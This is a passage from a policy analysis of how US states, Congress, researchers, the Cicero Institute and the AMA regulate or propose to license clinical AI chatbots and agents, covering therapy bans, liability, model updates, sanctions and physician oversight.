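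Other states restrict which titles AI agents can use. Oregon prohibits any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using a nursing title. Cooley reports that Delaware's HB 191 prohibits AI agents from using titles such as "doctor" and "registered nurse", from practising medicine, and from receiving a licence to do so. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa have instead proposed bills that would license AI providers of care.

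### Illinois, Nevada and the bans on AI therapy

Illinois regulates the service as well as the title. Under a law signed in August 2025, no "individual, corporation, or entity" may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Providing therapy through a chatbot alone therefore breaks the law even if the chatbot is labeled as software. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law also applies beyond AI. The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses therapists in the state, enforces it with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

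Nevada bans products that claim to provide mental health treatment, and violators face fines of up to $15,000. The law applies to clinicians and schools as well as AI companies. According to Quartz (2026), licensed providers may use AI for paperwork if they check its output, and school staff may use it for scheduling but cannot ask it whether a student is in crisis.

It is hard to decide what counts as therapy. A companion app built for friendship can have much the same conversation with a lonely user as an app built for treatment, and Fortune (2025) reported that products in this field were hard to define, let alone regulate. For example, the makers of Earkick, a chatbot that looks like a cartoon panda, first avoided calling it a therapist. They adopted the word after users put it in reviews, because it helped people find the app in searches. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday,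 they dropped therapy and medical terms again in autumn 2025 but did not limit access in Illinois, where one of them called the law "very muddy". The change in wording did not prevent the chatbot from responding to distressed users exactly as it had before.

By November 2026, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). These bans mostly rely on the states' power to license mental health professionals, but Maine treats unlicensed AI therapy as an unfair trade practice, which is a consumer protection matter, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Kentucky also used consumer protection law, along with privacy law, when it sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the product was unsafe for children.

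Vermont's ban has an exception that combines oversight of medical products with oversight of medical practice. A mental health professional may use software that is a medical device if a professional prescribes or recommends it and approves the services. But in autumn 2025 an FDA official said that none of the roughly 1,200 AI devices the agency had authorised were for mental health conditions, so clinicians had few options. Utah has no such ban, and its 2025 law lets mental health chatbots operate if they disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them.

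### The 2026 count of bills and laws

State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, by Manatt Health's count. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that governors in 22 states had signed 33 of them into law by the end of July. Using a different count, Lattof (2026) found in *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* that the number of bills rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025.

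Chatbots were the subject of 88 of the 2026 bills and twelve of the laws. Most of the twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and ten require the chatbot to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or similar crises and respond appropriately. Six prohibit chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health providers. Manatt Health found that no state had passed a broader 2026 bill covering false claims to any health care licence, although Delaware's law seems to do much of this.

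States also introduced about 20 bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but none had passed by the summer. One California bill would prevent developers from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the AI. Legislators seem to have found it easier to agree on what a chatbot must disclose than on who should be liable for its advice.

### Accurate labels on bad advice

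Suppose the violinist asks a chatbot about her shaking hands. It tells her that it is an AI and not a doctor, then suggests that she try her sister's propranolol without asking whether she has asthma. The state couldn't use a title law against the chatbot, because it claimed no title. The therapy bans might not apply either, since the advice is about a heart drug. The state would have to argue that the chatbot practised medicine, a question Pennsylvania may be able to avoid in its case.

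Patients have started to sue over the advice itself. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes another suit, which alleges that OpenAI's chatbot broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. A win in either case might make companies more careful, but such lawsuits require someone to be badly hurt and then connect the injury to the chatbot.

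In May 2026, New York's Senate passed a bill, S7263A, under which a chatbot's operator could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were not talking to a human. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day. According to Dechert, the bill was awaiting action in the state Assembly in June.

A therapy ban errs in the other direction, by prohibiting chatbots that help most of their users along with those that harm them. Illinois can fine a company for offering AI therapy without showing that the therapy is bad. The ban is defensible while nobody can reliably tell good chatbots from harmful ones, and enforcing it takes much less work than reading transcripts. But it would also keep a good product from people who can't find or afford a therapist.

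### Free speech as a defence

Chatbots produce words, so companies can argue that the First Amendment protects their output from state regulation. Character Technologies has already made this argument in another case, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims brought by the mother of a teenage boy who died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway refused on May 21, 2025, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it, according to FOX 13 News' *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death*.

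The ruling left the question open, and it concerned injury claims rather than a licensing law. The free speech group FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge analyzed the First Amendment issues only cursorily. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a broader worry that if chatbot output has no protection, a government could dictate what chatbots may express about gender or marriage. That is a good reason not to exclude all AI output from the First Amendment, but it doesn't follow that a chatbot may claim to have a medical licence.

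Pennsylvania's case has a fairly good chance of surviving this defence. States have long punished people who falsely claim to be doctors, and an order against false licence numbers would leave the chatbot free to discuss depression. The company's best reply is again that the chatbot's claim to be licensed is part of a story, because fiction has strong protection. A law against giving medical advice would be more vulnerable, since it would restrict what a chatbot tells people who want to hear it, even though the danger to patients comes mostly from the advice.

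States also face pressure from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In April 2026, xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block Colorado's general AI law, partly on First Amendment grounds. The Justice Department supported the suit on equal protection grounds, and a federal court halted enforcement. Colorado then replaced the law with a much narrower one. The executive order did not itself cancel any state law, so the title laws and therapy bans remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

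## Proposals to license AI systems or the companies that run them

Title laws and therapy bans restrict what a chatbot may claim or offer, but they don't require anyone to check whether its advice is good. Licensing could add that check, because a licensing body examines applicants before they treat patients and can investigate them afterward. Since 2025, researchers, a member of Congress and a think tank have proposed ways to license clinical AI.

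Two of the proposals appeared in medical journals. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing AI models much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes a new federal office to certify AI that treats patients independently. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let AI count as a prescriber under federal drug law. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would license the company running the AI.

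| Proposal | What holds the licence | Who grants it | On what evidence | Who can suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI model, for listed functions | Ideally a new federal board | Examinations, then a supervised pilot | The board; a hospital can also switch the model off locally |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | An AI system, for a defined scope in one setting | A new federal office | Examinations, then supervised work with patients | The office could refuse renewal; states would enforce their own rules |
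| Healthy Technology Act | AI technology, for drugs a state allows it to prescribe | A state, by statute, and the FDA | Whatever each of them requires | Either could withdraw its authorisation |
| AI Clinical Services Act | A company | The director of a state's licensing division | Results at least as good as a careful clinician's, normally over two provisional years | The same director |

### Licensing a model like a clinician

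Bressman and colleagues argue that the FDA's device system suits narrow tools but not generative AI, because developers keep changing these models and cannot list every use in advance. According to *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025), they also warn that a regulator can't easily tell whom to hold responsible when one product combines a base model from one company with additions from several others.

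Their alternative is modelled on a clinician's career, and Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the two step by step. Instead of a doctor's degree and national examinations, an AI model would undergo technical tests of the competencies its developer wants the licence to cover. Its supervised training would be a pilot, similar to a residency, at accredited health systems with expertise in AI.

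The model's licence would set a scope of practice, as a physician assistant's does. It would list the functions the model may perform, for which patients, and how closely a clinician must supervise each one. It might allow the model to renew the violinist's propranolol on its own but require a clinician to approve her first prescription. Each hospital would then choose which functions to use, as it now chooses which procedures a surgeon may perform there. A hospital committee would track the results and could switch the model off.

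Doctors have to complete continuing education, and those with a specialty certificate also take periodic knowledge tests. A model would take updated tests every year, and the board would review measures of its clinical performance. These requirements are stricter than those for doctors, who normally pass their licensing exams only once.

Digital boards would handle complaints and could put a model on probation, require a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its license. They would also publish a list of disciplined models and the plans for correcting them, whereas patients can't look up their doctor in the National Practitioner Data Bank.

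Liability would depend on how independently the model worked. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for high-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk ones that the model performed with more autonomy. This division is sensible if the clinician actually supervises the model, but it also gives a developer a reason to keep a clinician in charge in name only, since the clinician would then be liable for the model's mistakes.

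In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same issue, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and welcome its flexibility. They expect some central regulation will still be necessary, because someone has to assess a model's potential for harm before its release. Bressman and colleagues largely accept this and suggest that the FDA could keep that job, which would also spare developers from applying to 50 state boards.

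Rittenberg and colleagues' editorial also raises doubts that are harder to answer: who should take responsibility for an AI's errors, and whether anyone could build boards with enough expertise in medical AI. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a federal board, but they also suggest state medical boards could handle continuing oversight and discipline while a federal body harmonised standards. State boards can take years to deal with complaints about doctors, and they would have to learn to judge software as well.

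### A federal certificate that binds the states

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight inside the Department of Health and Human Services. Bergman explained to Penn LDI how the office might license an AI for a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the U.S. Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty examinations. It would then see a set number of patients at the centre while clinicians reviewed the cases. If it did well, the office would license it for a year or two to do defined tasks there, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing.

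Licensing an AI for one setting guards against a known problem, which is that good results from the vendor do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns hospitals of a dangerous reaction to infection, as proof. He makes a similar objection to a 2026 White House order on voluntary review of powerful models before release, because the review examines the model, while the risk to patients arises where someone deploys it. Licensing by setting has a drawback for clinics with no doctors, which have nobody on site to review the AI's cases during the supervised period. Remote reviewers could do it, but the places that most need the AI would find it hardest to complete that period.

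The federal certificate would bind the states. Congress would have to make it binding by statute, because an executive order cannot override state law on its own. States would stop certifying clinical competence and concentrate on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage. Developers' fees would fund the office, and medical training and specialty bodies would help set its tests.

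Under this arrangement, a state could accept that an AI is competent and still forbid it to prescribe. According to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*, however, AI companies are lobbying for a single federal pathway that would let them operate nationwide without following different rules in each state.

The proposal would also separate the power to certify an AI from much of the power to police it. If Iowa received complaints that a certified agent kept missing asthma, it could enforce its own rules against the clinics using the agent, but a federal office would issue the certificate. That office would need a way to collect complaints from every state, or it might renew the certificate without knowing about the complaints.

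### The Healthy Technology Act

The Healthy Technology Act (H.R. 238) would count AI and machine learning technology among the practitioners "licensed by law" who can prescribe drugs under federal law. The technology would qualify only if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug involved and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it.

Requiring both state and FDA authorisation is a strength, because neither a permissive state nor the FDA could create an AI prescriber alone. None of the systems in Utah's trials would clearly qualify today. Doctronic has an agreement with the state but no FDA authorisation. Even the agreement might not meet the state requirement, because Utah only promised not to enforce certain licensing rules, which is weaker than a statute authorising an AI to prescribe. LumineticsCore has FDA authorisation but only screens for disease.

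The bill's FDA condition, however, does not require the agency to have reviewed the technology for prescribing. Taken literally, the bill would let a state authorise an AI to prescribe because the FDA had cleared it to read X-rays. The maker would still need FDA permission to market it for prescribing, so this gap may matter little in practice, but a few extra words would close it. The bill also accepts emergency authorisations, which require less evidence of effectiveness than ordinary approval.

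H.R. 238 creates no examination, complaint process or penalty. A state would have to write those into its own statute. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for investigating an AI prescriber's prescriptions in that state.

The bill, introduced on January 7, 2025, is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* (2025). It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. An earlier bill with the same wording, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2023*, has already expired.

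### The Cicero Institute's company licence

The Cicero Institute, a conservative policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, published version 2.0 of its model bill in August 2026 and version 2.1 on September 25. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the same main provisions in version 2.1 and notes that the American Medical Association would instead license a function of an AI system.

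Any company offering fully autonomous clinical AI in the state would need a licence. The highest grade of licence would allow its AI, within an approved scope, to diagnose patients and prescribe anything except controlled substances without a human deciding each case. A company whose AI only supplies information or advises on non-urgent conditions would not need a licence.

If an agent missed the violinist's asthma, the Act would give her much of the protection she now lacks. She could complain to the director of the state's licensing division, who could subpoena the company's records and impose discipline ranging from a reprimand to license revocation. If she sued, the court would judge the AI by the standard of a reasonable human clinician in the same specialty, and she would have the legal protections of a provider–patient relationship. The company would also have to carry malpractice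 insurance and post a bond of at least $50,000.

Some of the Act's rules go beyond what boards do for doctors. The company may not show advertisements during a consultation, and the director can audit its referrals statistically. If its AI sends patients to an affiliated pharmacy far more often than normal, the company must justify the pattern. A board that relies on complaints would rarely notice such a pattern, since each patient sees only one referral.

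The Act is also written to avoid federal regulation. It defines autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device, and offers one class of licence for services that do not rely on FDA clearance. That definition is unreliable protection, because the courts in the stem-cell cases refused to let a state's definition of medical practice limit federal product law. The Act itself states that it does not authorise anything federal law expressly prohibits.

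### Provisions that limit the regulator

The director has 30 days to check whether an application is complete and another 90 to decide it, with a possible extension for ethical review. If the director misses the deadline, the company receives a provisional licence once its representative swears that it meets the minimum requirements. In version 2.0 this licence lasts at most 90 days and ends sooner if the director decides. A deadline is reasonable because agencies sometimes leave applications unanswered. But an agency with the workload of Utah's small AI office, which recently had about 40 new proposals, would probably miss some deadlines, and systems would then be licensed with only the selling companies having vouched for them.

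The director needs two-thirds of an advisory board to agree before adopting any general rule or benchmark that materially limits what licensed AI companies can do or makes it materially harder to enter the market. The director must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

The governor appoints the board's nine members and can dismiss them at will. Four are licensed health professionals, four are experts in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety, and one represents the public. Imposing a restriction requires a two-thirds vote, or six members, so any four members can block one. Even if the health professionals and the public member all agreed, they would need at least one expert's vote. Loosening a restriction does not require a two-thirds vote.

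The Cicero Institute presents the rule as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. That concern is fair, because professions have often used licensing to do this. But the rule also applies when there is good evidence of danger and four members are unconvinced. It would be safer to let the director act on written evidence and companies challenge the decision in court. The director can still discipline a single company without the board's vote, so the rule mostly hampers responses to faults that several companies share.

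During the provisional period, the director can limit where a company operates, how many patients it treats and which conditions it covers, and can require physicians to review its cases. But the limits on location and patient numbers have a large exception. With a physician's referral or attestation, the company can treat any consenting patient in the state who has several chronic conditions, lives in an area short of health professionals or cannot see a suitable clinician soon enough. These patients may need the service most, but they include many of the people an undiscovered fault could hurt badly.

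A company that substantially complies with the Act in this period would also get a cap on non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and disability. Each state would set the amount. The cap would not apply to economic losses, or to harm from gross negligence or worse. It would affect retired patients more than working ones, because retired patients have no lost wages to claim.

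The Act requires a company that runs autonomous AI to name a licensed physician as medical director to oversee safety and quality. The appointment does not make that doctor automatically liable for the AI's outputs. This is fair for an unforeseeable error, since nobody can personally check millions of consultations. The phrase "per-se" in the Act seems to leave room to hold a director liable for ignoring a known fault. But the Act bars other licensing boards from taking disciplinary action that restricts participation in lawful AI services, so a director accused of poor oversight could argue that the medical board has no authority over the matter.

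The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), copies most of this text. ALEC develops model bills with state legislators and posted this one as a draft for its members to debate.

### The access argument

Supporters of these licenses first point to patients who cannot see a clinician at all. An opinion article in STAT News (2026) cites projections that the country will lack tens of thousands of doctors within ten years, especially in primary care and rural areas. Adding places in medical schools and residencies will take years to help. AI that assists existing doctors lets each see more patients, but the number of doctors still limits the total, and the extra volume may burn them out. Bergman concludes that only AI that handles some care with little or no supervision can add enough capacity.

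The Cicero Institute adds that people will use AI for medical questions whatever legislatures decide. A ban, or years of waiting for FDA approval, would leave them with consumer apps that have no malpractice insurance and no oversight by a clinical regulator. The institute argues that a regulator who delays a useful service is also responsible for the patients who go untreated in the meantime. A licence would bring insurance, a legal duty to the patient and an official who can investigate. It would also allow insurers to cover the service, so that people who can't pay cash could use it. The institute thinks AI should enter medicine as nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, through supervised practice and gradual expansion.

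This is a strong argument, and safety concerns alone do not defeat it. For someone who would otherwise wait three months, an agent slightly worse than a good doctor could be much better than no care. The Act's standard is higher than this argument requires, because a company's agent must match a reasonably careful clinician for the company to get a full licence.

But the argument supports having a licence more than it supports this particular one, since a state could offer the same access without the two-thirds rule or the cap on damages. The Cicero Institute replies that companies won't invest without predictable rules. *Unleashing Clinical AI*, its summary for investors and start-ups, presents limits on liability and on restrictive rules as reasons to invest in autonomous care. Investors may well need to know the rules in advance, but predictable rules don't have to shift part of the cost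 of early mistakes onto injured patients.

### The Idaho and Iowa bills

Legislators in two states introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither passed. The last recorded action on the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 945* (2026), introduced on March 25, is its referral to the House Business Committee. Its opponents included free-market conservatives. Writing for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, scored the bill minus six because it would create a new board, charge fees, raise barriers to entry and impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

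The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would have given licensing power to an eleven-member board. It included the automatic provisional licence and the two-thirds rule, so restricting what AI providers could do would have taken eight votes. House lawmakers advanced it within a week of its introduction on March 18. At the hearing, a lobbyist for independent physicians said that a trained human should serve as a safety check while the models are so new. Only the Cicero Institute's lobbyist spoke in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026).

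The session ended on May 3, and the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *State of Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) lists the bill among those that legislators considered but did not pass. Legislators did pass a law that forbids chatbot operators from knowingly letting their chatbots pose as services that would typically require a professional licence. Both licensing bills came late in the legislative year, so their failure is only weak evidence of how they would do with a full debate in 2027.

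### When the model changes

Under Bressman and colleagues' plan, the developer would get the base model licensed and repeat its tests each year. A doctor who learns a new operation is still the same licensee, but a developer can replace most of what determines an agent's behaviour in one update and keep the product's name. If the developer updated the model monthly, most versions would reach patients between annual tests.

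Licensing the company avoids part of this problem, because the company remains accountable whichever version of the model it runs. The Cicero Institute's Act limits the AI to uses consistent with the specifications the company gave the state, and requires annual reports on the AI's performance. Companies and regulators could still disagree about how much a model can change before those specifications no longer describe it.

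The company must also keep an unalterable copy of each version for two years, including its instructions and internal settings, so that investigators can replay what it did with a patient. The requirement does not apply to parts the company cannot access, such as another developer's general-purpose language model, which could include the part that made a mistake. Two years is also short, because patients in many states can sue after that.

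The choice of licensee also affects how many agents a suspension stops. Suppose five companies build prescribing agents on the same base model, and a fault in the model makes all five overlook asthma. Suspending one company's license would leave the other four agents running, while suspending the model's license would stop all five, including any whose company had already added its own check. A license for the model would also do little about a company that deploys good software recklessly, for example by ignoring patients' complaints.

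The most workable arrangement is probably a company licence that lists each approved version and its base model and requires new tests for any change that could affect care. The FDA already does something similar for devices through predetermined change control plans. Regulators would also need to know which other licensees use the same base model.

### What an examination can predict

Language models have done well on questions in the style of the U.S. Medical Licensing Examination since 2023, so the median-score requirement in Bergman's proposal would probably exclude few leading systems. Examination questions usually include the relevant facts, whereas a patient may leave out the most important one. An agent could correctly answer every question about the danger of propranolol in asthma and still fail to ask the violinist whether she has asthma.

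Examinations have the same limitation for doctors. In 2021, the organisers of the U.S. licensing examination dropped the part in which candidates interviewed actors playing patients. But medical schools and residency programmes still spend years watching future doctors talk to patients. A model has no such record, so its test scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave in a consultation.

The supervised pilot would therefore have to provide most of the evidence. By the rule of three, clinicians would have to review about 3,000 encounters to be 95 percent sure of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, assuming they recognise it. A large health system could review that many. But a pilot at a leading academic hospital could miss errors that arise mainly elsewhere, such as those involving patients with incomplete records.

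### One fault in a thousand encounters

Suppose a doctor and an AI model both make the same kind of dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 encounters. The doctor has 4,000 encounters a year and the model has 10 million.

| | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty encounters a year | 4 | 10,000 |
| Faulty encounters in three years | 12 | 30,000 |
| Sound encounters lost in a one-year suspension | 3,996 | 9,990,000 |
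| Doctors needed to take over the work | 1 | 2,500 |

The model does far more harm than the doctor while an investigation continues, which is a good reason to be able to suspend it quickly. But suspending either licence also stops 999 sound encounters for every faulty one. Ten of the doctor's colleagues could cover the 4,000 lost visits by each taking on about eight more a week. Replacing the model would take 2,500 spare doctors. Nobody has that many, and an AI licensed to relieve a shortage would work mostly where doctors are scarce. Even if the state could find enough doctors, suspending the model would prevent no mistakes overall if they erred as often as it does.

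A regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend a widely used model, even for a serious fault. Restricting the licence is usually better. Suppose the model doesn't ask about asthma before prescribing drugs like propranolol, and these prescriptions account for 1 percent of its encounters, or 100,000 a year. Stopping only those would prevent all 10,000 faulty encounters and lose 90,000 sound ones, or nine for each faulty one, compared with 999 under full suspension. The company could then correct the interview, test the new version on thousands of old cases and ask to resume. Full suspension would make more sense if nobody could tell which patients were at risk, or if the company had hidden the problem.

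The model's fault could also be easier to notice than the doctor's. If one affected patient in 100 complained, the doctor's fault would lead to about one complaint every 25 years, and the model's to 100 a year. But if the complaints about the model were spread across 50 state boards, each board would receive about two a year and might treat them as isolated errors. This is a strong practical argument for a national complaint register that records which model and version treated the patient, even if states keep the power to issue licenses.

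### What a sanction can change

Discipline works on doctors partly because they fear it. A doctor who loses a licence may lose a career, and other doctors who hear about it may take more care. Suspending a model's licence does not deter the model, so any deterrent has to work through the people who build and run it, mostly by costing their company money.

The size of that cost depends on how a regulator counts violations. At $4 an encounter, the price of a Doctronic renewal, the model in the example would earn $40 million a year. The Idaho bill sets a maximum fine of $10,000 per violation, which would be trivial if the fault counted as one violation. If the regulator could fine the company for each of the 10,000 affected patients, the maximum would be $100 million, more than twice the model's annual revenue. The Cicero Institute's model bill leaves the amount blank and allows a penalty per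 violation per day.

Insurance has a similar problem of scale. The model bill's example of suitable coverage is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. If one in 100 of the AI model's faults caused a serious injury, 100 patients a year would have claims, and the $3 million would average $30,000 each. The bill tells companies to consider their number of encounters, however, so a careful regulator would demand far more coverage.

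A company can also treat fines as a business expense, or close and reappear under another name. Personal consequences for the people who run it would make that harder. Under federal law, the owners and operators of a clinical laboratory that loses its certificate generally cannot own or run another for two years. A state could apply the same rule to the executives and medical director of an AI company that loses its licence. They would not have to answer for every wrong prescription, but they would risk their careers if they knowingly left a fault in place.

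## The American Medical Association's plan for supervising clinical AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes licensing AI as a physician and wants a licensed doctor to stay in charge of it. The AMA, the main national association of American doctors, brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies and lobbies for the profession, but it cannot license or discipline anyone.

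The AMA's plan has a large practical advantage over the licensing proposals because it needs no new agency. If a doctor is in charge of the agent that renews the violinist's propranolol, her state's medical board can already investigate that doctor, and she can already sue the doctor for malpractice. How well this protects her depends on whether the doctor can tell when the agent is wrong.

### From the June resolution to the November policy

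In March 2026, physician Roxanne Tyroch sent a resolution to the AMA's section for doctors in private practice. In *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, Tyroch (2026) cited the Doctronic trial in Utah, the Healthy Technology Act and the Cicero Institute's model bill as reasons to act. She wanted the AMA to write model laws under which AI could not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. She also wanted a law to stop the FSMB, the medical boards' national association, from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". States grant those licences, so her request had the wrong target.

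The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted a less absolute position in June. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that it grew out of a resolution from the Texas delegation. The AMA will press for laws that require clinical AI to work within a physician-led team, at the direction of the treating physician. The tools would also have to preserve continuity of care, come with auditable data on their safety and efficacy, and be subject to suitable rules on liability and documentation. The delegates also asked the AMA to study licensing AI that performs clinical functions, so as of June the AMA had not formally ruled out such licensing.

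At the same meeting, the AMA also considered AI that health insurers use to refuse payment. It opposes letting these systems replace a physician's review and wants them audited every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Auditing after each significant change would suit a prescribing agent at least as well.

In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a broader statement on the role of doctors. According to the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Physicians would keep clinical judgement and accountability, and should help decide which responsibilities technology can safely support. This concedes more than Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) suggested when it presented the statement as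 an insistence that humans stay in the loop and that nothing can replace them.

The framework for AI agents followed in October. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its principle that an agent may perform clinical functions only if evidence supports it and its performance stays high. The framework has four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. This is a noticeable shift from June, when the AMA described AI as "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", because an agent that performs a clinical function is hard to describe as merely assistive.

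In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The AMA also distinguished between AI as a tool that supports health care and the practice of medicine.

### Authorising a function without licensing a practitioner

The October framework and the November policy are consistent if authorising a clinical function is different from licensing someone to practise medicine. A function is a task, such as renewing propranolol for a stable adult. Authorising it means deciding that a particular agent does the task well enough in a particular setting, and naming who is responsible for the results. A medical licence covers far more. The violinist's doctor can renew her prescription, but can also notice that she has lost weight, suspect her thyroid and order a blood test. An agent authorised only to renew prescriptions would have to refer her to someone else.

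In practice, this is close to the plan by Bressman and colleagues, whose licence for an AI model would also list permitted functions. The plans differ more in who answers for mistakes. Bressman and colleagues would let a board discipline the model itself, while the AMA would treat the model as a tool, so a board could address its mistakes only through a doctor.

The FSMB's April 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, also puts the responsibility on the physician. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason beyond "the software suggested it." This is a good rule for advice, but it is less helpful once an agent has already sent a prescription that no doctor saw, because the doctor can then explain only the decision to use the agent.

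The AMA's standing policy is meant to prevent that situation. It calls for a "qualified human" at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences. A qualified human is a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without AI. This person should be able to step in or override the system, "with few exceptions." An authorised renewal agent might be one of those exceptions. If so, the AMA's position is closer to Utah's than its public statements suggest. Otherwise, a physician has to approve every renewal, and the agent saves physicians much less time.

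### Who pays for a wrong renewal

On October 29 the AMA published a liability framework that sets out how different parties should bear responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). Since 2019 the AMA has held, as a general principle, that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and to prevent the harm.

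Tyroch reprints the AMA's more specific proposals for the law. The developer of an autonomous system for screening, diagnosis or treatment should have to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for them. IDx did this voluntarily for its retinal screening system. Anyone who requires the use of AI should be liable if the requirement prevents others from reducing the risk. A company that enforces a contract clause forbidding customers to discuss faults should be liable for the resulting harm. Physicians should not be liable for how a technology performs if they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about its quality and safety. Courts still apply each state's ordinary rules on malpractice and defective products.

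Suppose a clinic buys a renewal agent from a developer. The violinist has developed asthma since her last prescription, and another doctor has given her an inhaler. The agent renews her propranolol, and she has an asthma attack that puts her in the hospital. The table applies the AMA's principles to five versions of this case.

| What went wrong | Who could have known | Who could have prevented it | Who should pay |
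|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never asks about asthma, and nobody reviews the renewal | Developer, by testing the interview | Developer | Developer |
| The clinic cut the agent off from records that list the inhaler | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic |
| A physician saw the inhaler on the screen and approved anyway | Physician | Physician, or a developer whose agent should have flagged it | Physician, perhaps with the developer |
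| A physician approved from a screen that left out the inhaler | Whoever designed the screen | Whoever designed the screen | Developer or clinic |
| The clinic's owner requires physicians to approve 120 renewals an hour | Owner | Owner | Owner, perhaps with the developer |

This division seems fair in every row. It gives the developer a reason to test the interview and the clinic a reason to connect the records. If the signing doctor always paid, neither would have much reason to act.

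But it is harder to apply than it looks in the table. The violinist knows only that she received the wrong drug. The developer has the agent's logs, the clinic has the records of what the physician saw, and each will have a reason to blame the other. She would be better off if she could recover her full damages from the clinic and leave the clinic, the developer and their insurers to argue over how much each owes.

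The rule about what a physician has reason to know also gives doctors an incentive not to ask for the developer's error reports, because a doctor who never asked can claim not to have known about the asthma fault. The AMA partly deals with this by listing the information that developers should disclose and telling physicians to think carefully before using a product whose maker won't provide it. A court could go further and treat a failure to ask as negligence.

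The AMA's two main demands are also in some tension. It wants physicians to have authority over AI, but it also lobbies for rules that would limit their liability for AI errors. Normally, a person with the final say over a decision answers for it. The AMA can rightly reply that nobody should be liable for a fault they had no way of seeing. But a physician who had no way of seeing a fault was not providing much oversight of it either, so the physician's sign-off should not reassure the patient.

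### How often doctors catch an AI's mistakes

People tend to follow automated advice even when they could have found the right answer without it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating presented as an AI system's, but the researchers chose the suggestions and made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

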